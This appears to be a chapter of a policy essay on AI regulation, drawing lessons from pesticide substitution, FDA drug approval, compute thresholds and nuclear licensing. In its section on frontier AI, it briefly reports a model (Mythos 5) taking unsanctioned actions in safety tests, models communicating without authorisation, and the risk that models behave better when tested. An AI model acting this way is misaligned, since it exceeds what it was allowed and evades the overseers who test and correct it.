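The figures in Davis do not fit the account that farmers gave up DDT in 1972 and took up organophosphates in 1973. The table shows pesticide use in American agriculture in millions of pounds. Its last row is the total for the organophosphates in Davis's lists, which omit minor products. Aldrin is a relative of DDT that the EPA banned a little later.

| Millions of pounds | 1966 | 1971 | 1976 |
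|---|---|---|---|
| DDT | 27.0 | 14.3 | banned |
| Aldrin | 14.8 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Methyl parathion | 8.0 | 27.6 | 23.4 |
| All listed organophosphates | 35.6 | 58.5 | 78.3 |

Organophosphate use rose by about 43 million pounds over the decade, and slightly more than half of the increase came before the ban. Use of methyl parathion, the substitute that worried Ruckelshaus most, more than tripled before 1972 and then declined.

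The replacement of DDT also does not explain all of the later increase in organophosphate use. Four products that farmers used on maize (phorate, disulfoton, fonofos and terbufos) account for about 13 of the 20 million pounds added after 1971, and on maize they mainly replaced aldrin. Use of another organophosphate, EPN, reached 6 million pounds by 1976 and may have replaced some DDT.

DDT use had also been falling long before it was banned. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) gives a peak of nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 and about 13 million in 1971, a fall of more than four fifths. Insects had become resistant, better products had appeared, and people had begun to worry about the environment. Regulation also contributed, because the government had restricted some uses from 1969.

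The 1972 order on its own therefore probably caused a modest part of the move to organophosphates. Nobody can give an exact share, because methyl parathion might have declined faster if DDT had stayed on sale. The critics have a better case against the full set of restrictions on DDT, aldrin and related chemicals between 1969 and 1975, but the number of extra poisonings is unknown for those too. Davis reports that the United States may have had as many as 10,000 organophosphate poisonings a year in the 1990s, but gives no comparable figure for the 1960s.

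According to EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975), DDT in the average American diet fell by 86 per cent between 1970 and 1973, and levels in Lake Michigan trout roughly halved. Much of that improvement must have come from the earlier decline in use, because the ban took effect only on the last day of 1972. The ban did stop farmers from returning to DDT, and cost cotton growers about a dollar per acre per year. Bald eagles, ospreys and brown pelicans later recovered. Despite his criticism, Davis called the ban "very important" in Purdue University's *Pesticides’ effects on sustainability*.

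His main complaint is about the decades that followed, when regulators were looking for chemicals that caused cancer or lingered in the environment. Most organophosphates appeared to do neither, so they stayed on the market even though toxicologists, manufacturers and Carson knew how poisonous they were. *Hidden Consequences of Banning DDT* (Hamblin, 2016), a review of the book, stresses that Congress had settled for warning labels under pressure from companies. In 1996 Congress told the EPA to reassess pesticide limits in food, and the agency finished its review of the organophosphates' combined risks in 2006, 34 years after the DDT order.

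In 1972 British chemists discovered a better substitute, permethrin, a synthetic version of a natural insecticide. It is far less poisonous to mammals than parathion. By 1982 cotton growers were applying permethrin and a similar product at about half a pound per acre, in place of mixtures containing methyl parathion that had needed 3 to 9 pounds. These newer chemicals are, however, very toxic to fish and honeybees. An assessment made in 1973 would have missed the switch to them.

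### Industry data and working conditions

Regulators who consider every substitute can still make bad decisions if their information is unreliable. Manufacturers supply most safety data on pesticides, and they often pay a laboratory to produce it. Industrial Bio-Test, which worked for many chemical and drug companies, was one of the largest such laboratories in the United States in the 1970s. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an investigator at the Food and Drug Administration, found serious discrepancies in one of its rat studies. Later inspections showed that staff had invented results and, when animals died during experiments, replaced them with healthy ones. Government reviewers eventually rejected about seven in ten of the studies they audited, and in 1983 a jury convicted three former managers of fraud.

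An invalid study leaves it unknown whether a pesticide is dangerous, and the EPA generally left the affected products on sale while manufacturers repeated the work. Since so many companies had used the same laboratory, its misconduct cast doubt on many registrations at once, much as Irregular's mistakes affected four AI developers. The government then required laboratories to keep detailed records and open them to inspectors, which makes fraud harder but does not force a company to hand over results it would rather withhold. *Unreasonable Risk*, by the American campaign group Beyond Pesticides, reports that when the EPA offered an amnesty from large fines in 1991 and 1992, chemical companies turned in more than 10,000 unpublished studies suggesting that products already on sale could be harmful.

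A British dispute centred on a different kind of missing information. The weedkiller 2,4,5-T, an ingredient of the Agent Orange that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, contained traces of dioxin. From the late 1970s the farmworkers' union campaigned for a ban, citing miscarriages and illnesses among its members and their families. The government's Advisory Committee on Pesticides reviewed the science several times and concluded that the product was safe if used as recommended.

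Alan Irwin, a sociologist, describes the dispute in *Citizen Science* (1995). Farmworkers answered that farms rarely used pesticides in the recommended way. Protective clothing was missing or too hot to work in, sprayers leaked, and a worker whose employer wanted a field finished could not always wait for the wind to drop. The committee was expert in toxicology, but its conclusion also rested on an assumption about farms, where the workers, like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, had practical knowledge that the official experts lacked.

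The workers' account of farm conditions did not prove that 2,4,5-T had caused the miscarriages. The EPA suspended most US uses of the chemical in 1979 after a study of miscarriages in Oregon, but other scientists heavily criticised that study. The British committee may have judged the harmful dose correctly but misjudged how much people were exposed to. It would have learned more about exposure from unannounced farm visits than from another review of the laboratory evidence.

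American law rested on a similar assumption about organophosphates. Ruckelshaus believed that a trained user could apply them "with complete safety". But the 1972 law let an untrained person spray the most dangerous pesticides under a certified applicator's supervision. According to Davis, Congress barred the EPA in 1975 from testing applicators' knowledge of a pesticide's dangers.

The British committee's approval created a second-order risk only if it led employers to take fewer precautions than they would have taken without it. Irwin provides stronger evidence that precautions were missing than about why they were missing.

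### Sri Lanka's two kinds of ban

In the early 1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and many of those who died had taken pesticides. People often acted on impulse and took whatever was in the house, so their survival depended partly on how poisonous the local farm chemicals were. The government had banned parathion and methyl parathion in 1984. By 1995 it had stopped imports of the remaining pesticides in the World Health Organization's most hazardous class, and in 1998 it banned the insecticide endosulfan.

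Sri Lanka's suicide rate peaked at about 47 per 100,000 people in 1995 and had roughly halved by 2005. David Gunnell and colleagues (2007) counted 19,769 fewer suicides in the decade from 1996 than in the decade before. There was no control group, so other changes could have contributed, but they found that unemployment, alcohol, divorce and the civil war did not account for the pattern. Hospitals continued to admit many poisoned patients, but a smaller share of them died, as one would expect if the bans made the available chemicals less deadly without much changing people's distress.

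Here too, many farmers turned to a substitute, endosulfan, after they lost access to the most toxic organophosphates. Recorded deaths from endosulfan rose from one in 1994 to 50 in 1998 (Roberts et al., 2003). The government then banned it, and over the next three years the number of deaths fell to three. Officials caught the problem because hospitals recorded which chemical each patient had taken.

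The bans do not seem to have reduced harvests. Gamini Manuweera and colleagues (2008) compared yields of rice and other crops before and after the bans and found no drop they could attribute to the bans. Yields varied a lot from year to year, so the comparison could have missed a small loss, but it would probably have shown a serious one.

Sri Lanka took a much more drastic step in late April 2021, when President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's government announced that it would stop importing synthetic fertilisers and pesticides so that the whole country could farm organically. The ban took effect within days, but Sri Lanka could not produce or buy nearly enough organic fertiliser. Farmers protested, and the government lifted the general ban in November. Rice production in 2022 was about a third lower than in 2021. Lack of fertiliser probably caused most of the fall, and a shortage of foreign currency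 kept imports scarce after November, so the 2022 harvest is weak evidence of what a ban on pesticides alone would have done.

The earlier bans covered a short list of products that doctors had linked to deaths, and farmers could buy other insecticides that worked about as well. Officials introduced the bans over more than a decade, which gave them time to notice the problem with endosulfan. In 2021 the government banned whole categories of chemicals at once, regardless of how harmful each one was, and expected farmers to replace them within one growing season. Moving more slowly would not have been enough by itself, because phasing out fertiliser over ten years with nothing to replace it would still have reduced the harvest. A sudden ban on one very poisonous insecticide might have caused little trouble if farmers could buy good alternatives.

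### European farmers after the neonicotinoid restrictions

Europe's restrictions on neonicotinoids fall somewhere between these cases. Farmers mostly applied these insecticides as a seed coating, and the chemical spread through the growing plant, including into the pollen and nectar that bees eat. In December 2013 the European Union began restricting the use of three neonicotinoids on crops that attract bees, and in 2018 it banned all outdoor use of those three.

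Jonas Kathage and colleagues (2018) surveyed 800 farmers in eight European regions about their response to the first restrictions. Among those who had relied on the restricted products, some bought seed with a different coating and some planted untreated seed. Many also sprayed more, mostly with pyrethroids, the chemical family that includes permethrin. Pyrethroids kill bees too, but spraying young rape plants in autumn, when they are not in flower, exposes fewer bees than spraying in spring. The survey therefore shows that farmers switched, but not whether bees ended up better or worse off.

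Pyrethroids worked less well for English oilseed rape growers, because many of the beetles that attack the young crop were already resistant to them. The area planted with rape in the United Kingdom fell by more than half between 2012 and 2021. Dry autumns and prices also contributed, and some growers switched to other crops. If British food companies then imported rapeseed from countries that still allow neonicotinoids, some of the danger to bees moved abroad, where a British or European survey would not detect it.

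### Training-compute thresholds

Substitution has been much harder to demonstrate for AI, and predictions that users would change models after the June order on Anthropic remain mostly unconfirmed. Developers could also cause substitution. Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, so they would not cover an equally dangerous model built with less.

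Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. In *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) point out that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 also treat compute as a proxy for risk. They object that a small model can also do harm in a sensitive setting.

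*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why such proxies tend to go wrong. Legislators often cannot write their real purpose into a rule, so they regulate something easier to measure that usually correlates with it. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. A rule is underinclusive if it misses cases its purpose covers, and overinclusive if it catches cases its purpose does not. Every proxy is somewhat underinclusive and somewhat overinclusive, but a speed limit is still more useful than an instruction to drive safely. Misspecification happens when the proxy diverges so far from the purpose that the rule stops working or does harm.

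American export controls on supercomputers had the same problem in the 1990s. They were meant to keep hostile governments from designing missiles and nuclear weapons on American machines, and they used speed as a proxy, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991, but ordinary computers became so fast that officials had to raise it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 85,000 in 2000. By then engineers had learned to link many cheap computers into a cluster that could outperform most supercomputers, so anyone could exceed the limit using computers that were each below it. The government still kept this type of control until 2006.

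In a more recent case, the Commerce Department began requiring licences in October 2022 to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia deliberately altered two of its chips to fall outside the rule and sold the altered versions there. The department closed that gap a year later. The altered chips were substitutes in much the same sense as methyl parathion, because customers bought them when the rule prevented them from getting the originals.

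Cheaper computing and better training methods can make a fixed compute threshold too low for some AI models and too high for others. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from 1,000 dollars to 5 between 2017 and 2021. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^25 operations to produce today and the requirement halves every year. After two years a developer could produce it with 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more companies with harmless models pass the threshold and have to comply.

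*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that compute was the most suitable measure at the time for identifying models that deserved scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and can be expressed as a number. The correlation has since weakened but not disappeared. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter (one of the adjustable numbers the model uses to process a word) for each token of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 it released R1, built on V3, and reported scores in mathematics and programming close to those of o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models.

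Later that year Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model. Ranking the two by compute would therefore have placed the weaker model higher, but both probably exceeded 10^25, so the European rule would still have covered them. Epoch also expected OpenAI's next generation to need more compute again. Most leading developers no longer publish these figures, so outsiders must rely on estimates.

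Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using compute to choose which models to test and basing any release decision on the results. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes a similar position and adds that the threshold needs an update mechanism. Testing can clear harmless large models, but dangerous small ones fall below the threshold and are never tested. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers instead of individual models. That would cover an efficient model from a large laboratory but might miss the same model from a small firm.

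The comparison with pesticides is weaker in explaining why developers use less compute. Cotton growers would have kept using some DDT if the law had let them, but AI developers try to use less compute with or without a rule because compute is expensive, as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* notes. DeepSeek's efficiency is therefore poor evidence of evasion. A cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP, with few just above it, would be much better evidence. Developers also have less incentive to evade the rule than farmers did, because they can still release a model above the threshold if they do extra work, whereas farmers could no longer buy DDT.

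The harm from substitution would also be different for AI. Replacing DDT with methyl parathion exchanged a slow danger to wildlife for a fast one to workers, and toxicologists knew this before the ban. A model trained below the threshold might be dangerous in the same way as one above it, and nobody would know until someone tested it. The toxicity of a given dose of methyl parathion is fixed, whereas a model's abilities can grow after training if the developer gives it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

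In one respect, the AI rules leave a wider gap than American pesticide law did. Organophosphates needed registration, as DDT did, so the EPA already had the power to restrict them but was slow to use it. A compute threshold leaves smaller models outside the stricter rules from the start. The European Commission can bring in a model below the 10^25 threshold if it judges the model as capable as those above it, but it first has to know that the model exists. Sri Lanka's officials noticed endosulfan because hospitals were already recording which chemical had poisoned each patient.

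## Medicine approval and the two errors of a licensing body

American law demands more of a new medicine than of a new pesticide, because the medicine's manufacturer must test it on people and show that it works. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this kind of system "approval regulation". The regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The power to refuse makes the testing stricter, because a firm that needs permission will run its trials the way the regulator wants. A firm with other drugs in development also has reason to behave well, since it will need the regulator's permission again.

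A licensing body can make two errors. It can permit something harmful (wrongful approval), or block or delay something beneficial (wrongful refusal). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, owes much of its reputation to avoiding a wrongful approval.

### Thalidomide

In 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe birth defects, especially missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, Merrell could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency, thought the safety evidence was poor. She declared the application incomplete. Each time Merrell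 sent more material, the 60 days restarted, and she declared it incomplete again.

A British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for months worried Kelsey before she suspected birth defects. She later asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to the birth defects, and Grünenthal took the drug off the market. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

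West Germany had several thousand affected babies, while the United States, with more than three times the population, had 17 known cases. Some of the American mothers had got the drug from Merrell, which had given more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use, a practice the law barely controlled. American sales would have lasted less than a year before Lenz's warning, so the exact number of children Kelsey protected is unknown, but it could easily be in the thousands.

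Kelsey's delay was valuable because doctors elsewhere discovered the drug's defect in the meantime. If every country had held the drug back without testing it in pregnancy, they might all have approved it later with the defect still undiscovered. Delaying an AI model likewise protects people only if somebody uses the time to look for its faults or to repair the systems it could attack.

Congress strengthened the law in 1962. The FDA now had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, and companies had to prove that it was effective as well as safe. The approval requirement closed the gap that Kelsey had worked around. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which the FDA could already have refused as unsafe, so it needs a separate justification.

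### Visible and invisible victims

Parents whose child was harmed by thalidomide could name the drug, the company and the officials who had allowed it, but people who die because a good drug arrives two years late usually don't know it would have saved them. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 people a year and kill 50. An official who approves it may have to explain 50 deaths to Congress, while one who delays it for a year causes a net loss of 950 lives and may never hear about it. Michael Power's work on officials' reputations implies that a reviewer who wants to avoid blame will ask for more evidence than patients would want.

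Patients can change this by making themselves visible, as AIDS activists did in October 1988 when they surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. Later that month the agency published rules, already in preparation, to speed up the development of drugs for life-threatening diseases. People with AIDS knew which drugs they were waiting for and had organised around their illness, which is much harder for people who do not yet know they will fall ill.

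The wrongful refusal of an AI model may be more visible than this argument suggests. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, security professionals published an open letter within two days because they knew which models they had lost. Developers also have the money and motive to complain about a delay. But the public hears much less about a model that officials hold back before launch, as they did with GPT-5.6.

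### How strict a trial should be

Fear of blame doesn't prove that the FDA is too cautious. One way to check is to estimate the harm from each type of error and calculate the standard of proof that minimises the total harm. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat did this for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019). The details below come from an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015).

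In a typical trial, half the patients take the new drug and half take a placebo or an existing treatment. Chance alone can make a useless drug look good. The usual standard for approval allows a 2.5 per cent probability of this, whatever the disease. This probability is the trial's significance threshold, and raising it makes approval easier.

The researchers assumed that a new drug is equally likely to have a modest benefit or to have no benefit and cause side effects. On a scale where death counts as 1, they set the harm of approving an ineffective drug at 0.07 per patient, based on national data on harm from medical treatment. The harm of rejecting an effective drug depends on how much death and disability the disease causes, and is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

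Each trial produces a score, which measures the difference between the two groups in units of its expected random variation. Useless drugs score zero on average. The best cut-off for approval is:

cut-off = s/2 − ln(r)/s

Here *s* is the average score of an effective drug, which increases with trial size, and *r* is the harm of rejecting an effective drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one. If the two errors are equally harmful, *r* is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the cut-off is halfway between the average scores of useless and effective drugs.

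The usual cut-off is 1.96. For pancreatic cancer, *r* is about 10. With 1,027 patients in each group, *s* is about 2.83, so the cut-off falls to 1.42 − 0.82, or about 0.6. A useless drug would beat that score about 28 per cent of the time. For prostate cancer, *r* is only about 0.7, so the cut-off rises slightly to 2.25, which a useless drug would beat about 1.2 per cent of the time.

| Disease | Cost per patient of rejecting an effective drug | Best number of patients in each group | Best significance threshold |
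|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

A larger trial gives more reliable results, but it exposes more patients to a drug that may be useless and makes everyone else wait longer for one that works. The best trial for pancreatic cancer is therefore less than half the size of the best one for prostate cancer.

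If 100 effective and 100 useless drugs for pancreatic cancer were each tested on 1,027 patients per group, the usual threshold would approve about 81 of the effective drugs and two or three of the useless ones. The higher threshold would approve about 99 and 28. Approving 18 more effective drugs would justify approving 25 more useless ones if losing an effective drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, in trials of the recommended size, the usual threshold would approve only about one more useless drug and one more effective drug than the best threshold. Under this model, the usual standard therefore seems far too strict for the deadliest diseases but only slightly too lenient for the mildest on the list.

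These results depend heavily on the assumed 50 per cent chance that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that a 60 per cent chance would raise the best threshold for pancreatic cancer to 51.2 per cent. By the same formulas, a 40 per cent chance would lower it to between 17 and 18 per cent. The threshold stays well above 2.5 per cent under all three assumptions. The model also gives every drug the same side effects and leaves out the possibility that a useless drug draws patients away from a better one. In the final version, Isakov and colleagues put the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

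An AI regulator could use the same reasoning to set a stricter standard for a model that might help with a biological weapon than for one that might give bad tax advice. But it would have to guess most of the numbers, because nobody has national statistics on deaths caused by approving or delaying AI models.

### Peltzman's estimate of lost medicines

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known attempt to measure the harm from wrongful refusal. Peltzman studied how the 1962 law affected the supply of new medicines. American companies introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year as medicines in the decade before the law, but about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the earlier figures to predict how many would have been introduced without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to it.

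He also found little sign that the law had kept ineffective drugs off the market, since doctors had already been quick to abandon drugs that did not work. He concluded that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines.

As in his car study, the result depends on the prediction. The number of new medicines had peaked in 1959 and was already falling before Congress acted, perhaps because chemists had made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide would also have made companies and doctors more careful under any law. Henry Grabowski and colleagues (1978) tried to separate these influences by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. The number of new drugs relative to research spending fell in both countries, but more steeply in the United States, so regulation probably caused part of the American decline.

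Critics also objected that Peltzman counted minor variations on existing drugs the same as breakthroughs. If companies mostly dropped the minor variations, patients lost much less than the totals suggest.

Later evidence casts doubt on Peltzman's claim that ineffective drugs were a small problem. After 1962 the FDA had the National Academy of Sciences re-examine drugs that the agency had approved for safety alone. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products and judged 1,051, about three in ten, ineffective. Doctors had evidently not abandoned all of these on their own. Peltzman was probably right that the 1962 law deprived patients of some useful medicines, but he probably overestimated how many and underestimated the law's benefits.

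### The coronavirus test of February 2020

Wrongful refusal is easier to see when a regulator approves only one product and that product fails. On 4 February 2020 the American health secretary, Alex Azar, declared that the new coronavirus justified emergency authorisation of tests. The same day, the FDA authorised a test made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The CDC began sending kits to state laboratories, and by 8 February some laboratories were reporting that the kits gave a positive signal in clean water.

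CDC scientists later traced the false signals to contamination of one of the test's three components and a design flaw in another. According to an internal CDC review that NPR published that November, a late quality check had suggested that the kit could fail about a third of the time, but the laboratory released it anyway. In *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the health department's Office of Inspector General blamed weak internal controls.

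Many hospital and university laboratories could make their own coronavirus tests and could have filled the gap. The FDA normally let certified laboratories use tests they had designed without asking first. But after Azar made his declaration, which was meant to speed up testing, the agency expected them to obtain an emergency authorisation.

On 26 February the CDC told state laboratories that they could use the kit without its most troublesome component. On 29 February the FDA let certified laboratories use their own tests once they had checked them, and apply for authorisation afterwards. By then three weeks had passed since the first reports of the defect, and the virus had been spreading largely undetected. Nobody knows how many infections earlier testing would have prevented, because that also depends on how officials and patients would have responded to the results.

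The official test was a single point of failure only because the rules kept other tests out. The faulty kit would have done much less damage if other laboratories had been free to use their own tests, and the strict rule would have done little harm if the kit had worked. South Korea also required authorisation, but it approved its first commercial test on the same day, 4 February, and had approved four by the end of the month. A licensing system can therefore move quickly and avoid relying on one product.

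Relaxing the rules also caused wrongful approvals. In March the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without authorisation. Many were inaccurate, and in May the agency began to require evidence. The Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) found that the agency had often increased testing but lowered its quality.

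An AI licensing law that relied on one government tester would be vulnerable to an accident that halted the tester's work, like the one at AISI in July 2026. Congress could let a second body test models in an emergency, but private evaluators paid by developers have conflicts of interest.

### Review deadlines

Congress and the drug industry tackled delay in 1992 by having companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return agreed to targets for review times. The agency promised to decide on 90 per cent of new drug applications within a set period, which by 2008 was 10 months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

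Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that faster decisions might have made some drugs less safe. They found that 14 per cent of drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, against 3 per cent of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the FDA withdrew the drug or added a "black box", the agency's strongest warning.

The FDA could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official there, also said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the comparison group consists of the unusual cases.

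Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records had missed many too. He released his data with a 151-page memo. His corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, showed black box warnings for 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) and 5 per cent of the 226 others (about 11). At the second group's rate, the first would have had about four. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but with so few drugs, a handful of disputed warnings would change it noticeably.

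The gap also does not prove that haste was to blame. A drug with worrying side effects takes longer to review, so it may reach the deadline because it is risky. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions pile up before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the link it drew to safety in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had already answered the 2008 paper.

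Some evidence for the effect of haste comes from deadlines not set by law. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals in many countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. The date does not make an application riskier, although officials might leave difficult cases until the end of the year. These results make it more likely that rushing does some harm, and they suggest that removing formal deadlines would not stop the rushing.

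The deadlines may have been worthwhile even if they made some approvals worse. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews gave patients between 140,000 and 310,000 extra years of life. As an upper limit on the harm, they used the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, which they estimated at about 56,000 years. They did not count harm from dangerous drugs that stayed on sale, but that harm would have to be very large to reverse the result.

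### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Approval regulation works for medicines partly because of how companies make, test and sell them. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions this kind of regulation depends on and argue that frontier AI met several of them poorly in 2024.

A regulator first has to know what it is approving. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or customer can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Approving that model once would ignore the safeguards. Approving every version separately would be safer, but could overwhelm the regulator with minor updates. A law can require a new review after a "substantial" change, but it then has to define which changes are substantial.

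Regulators can also combine doctors' reports on thousands of patients because the patients all took the same drug. A report about one customer's modified AI model may be of little use in assessing another's.

Measuring the risk is harder still. Drug reviewers know many of the ways a drug can do harm, such as damaging the liver, and can estimate how often it will do so from a trial on people similar to future patients. AI testers can count failures too. The British AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, but the institute chose the task and switched off the filters, so that rate does not predict how often the model would misbehave for ordinary users. Testers have no failure rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI tests to the financial stress tests conducted before 2008, which did not include a severe enough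 fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than outside it.

The regulator also has to see the tests. An American company must register an experimental drug before trying it on people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials. AI developers can test a model privately and decide what to report. One of OpenAI's teams noticed unauthorised communication by its models weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but nobody escalated it. A law could require developers to keep records of such findings and hand them over. But even the FDA has trouble enforcing its requirements. It approved a group of drugs in 2008 on condition that their makers carry out 85 further studies, and five years later the companies had completed only 26.

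AI development is partly visible. The largest training runs need huge data centres, so the companies that rent out computing power could report them. Smaller models are harder to spot, and compute thresholds miss them too. Secret development matters more for AI than for medicines. An abandoned drug usually sits harmlessly in a laboratory, but someone could steal and use an unreleased model. A regulator that acted only at release would miss both this danger and any harm a developer caused by using the model internally.

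AI best meets the condition on industry structure, because a few well-known companies build most of the strongest models. This could change if training becomes cheaper. Medicines have a second layer of protection that AI mostly lacks, because doctors and pharmacists have professional duties to patients.

Carpenter and Ezell regard poorly defined risks and weak enforcement as the main obstacles. They think it is too early to call these insurmountable, since better tests and experience with lighter rules could ease some of the difficulties. American drug law itself took decades to develop. A 1906 law let officials remove bad drugs only after they had gone on sale, and pre-market review for most medicines came in the 1930s. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if AI regulation developed as gradually, a severe accident might happen before the regulator had learned enough. *Certified Safe* (2024),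 a report that favours approval regulation for frontier AI, also recommends taking preparatory steps first.

Nuclear reactors, which Carpenter and Ezell also mention, are much harder to build in secret than either medicines or small AI models.

### Time limits for AI reviews

The evidence on deadlines applies differently to different American AI proposals. Executive Order 14409 gives government testers up to 30 days with a model but no say in whether it is approved, so they might rush their tests but could not approve a model too hastily.

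The deadline in the American AI Security Act resembles the one in the drug law of 1938 more than the FDA's modern deadlines. If the FDA misses a deadline today, the company still has to wait for permission, whereas an AI developer could release its model if the NSA missed the bill's 30-day limit. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026) noticed a similar feature in a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it ran out of time. IST warned that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity.

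An agency could quickly fall behind if several developers submit models at once. Suppose it has one team, each review takes 20 days, and four developers submit models on the same day. The team finishes the reviews on days 20, 40, 60 and 80. With a 30-day limit, three models are released without a completed review. If the agency can extend every limit to 60 days, only the fourth model is. With two teams, the agency would finish all four reviews within 40 days. Since competing developers often release models close together, the agency needs enough staff to handle its busiest month.

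Thirty days is also short compared with the FDA's 10 months, and FDA reviewers start with years of results from the company's trials. NSA staff would have to work out what the model can do, perhaps by testing it themselves. Rushed reviewers might overlook dangerous abilities, or protect themselves by recommending changes they had not had time to think through. If the deadline passes without a decision, the model reaches the public without any official having approved it, and it may be unclear who is to blame for any harm it does.

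The bill could let the NSA pause the review deadline when a developer's submission is incomplete. Kelsey's use of this power saved lives in 1961, but an official who feared blame could also use it to delay a harmless model indefinitely. Limiting the number of pauses and requiring a written reason for each would make this harder. Congress could also require the agency to finish overdue reviews after release and let it withdraw a dangerous model. Withdrawal would help only with models that the developer still controls, since nobody can recall one that people have downloaded.

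Finally, the agency could publish the date on which it finished each review, along with any serious problems found later. Researchers could then check whether models cleared in the last few days before a deadline have more of these problems, as Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn did for drugs. With perhaps a dozen or two major models a year, a clear answer would take a long time.

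## Nuclear regulation and the model of an international agency

Unlike the FDA, which has never had the job of increasing medicine sales, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to promote the industry it regulated. A 1954 law required it to help private companies build reactors, and also to license those reactors and keep them safe. Any fault its licensing staff found was therefore bad news for the commission's own programme.

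### The split of 1974

In 1964 and 1965, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated an earlier Atomic Energy Commission study of the worst possible reactor accident. Reactors had grown larger, and the new estimates were much worse. The commission did not release them until 1973.

A bigger dispute concerned emergency cooling. If a large pipe bursts and a reactor loses its water, backup pumps have to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water failed to reach the model core. The AEC issued interim rules and, in January 1972, began hearings on them that lasted more than a year. Some of its own experts testified that they doubted the rules. The model differed from a full-size reactor, so the tests did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. But outsiders could not tell whether the AEC was defending the systems because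 the evidence supported them or because it wanted more reactors.

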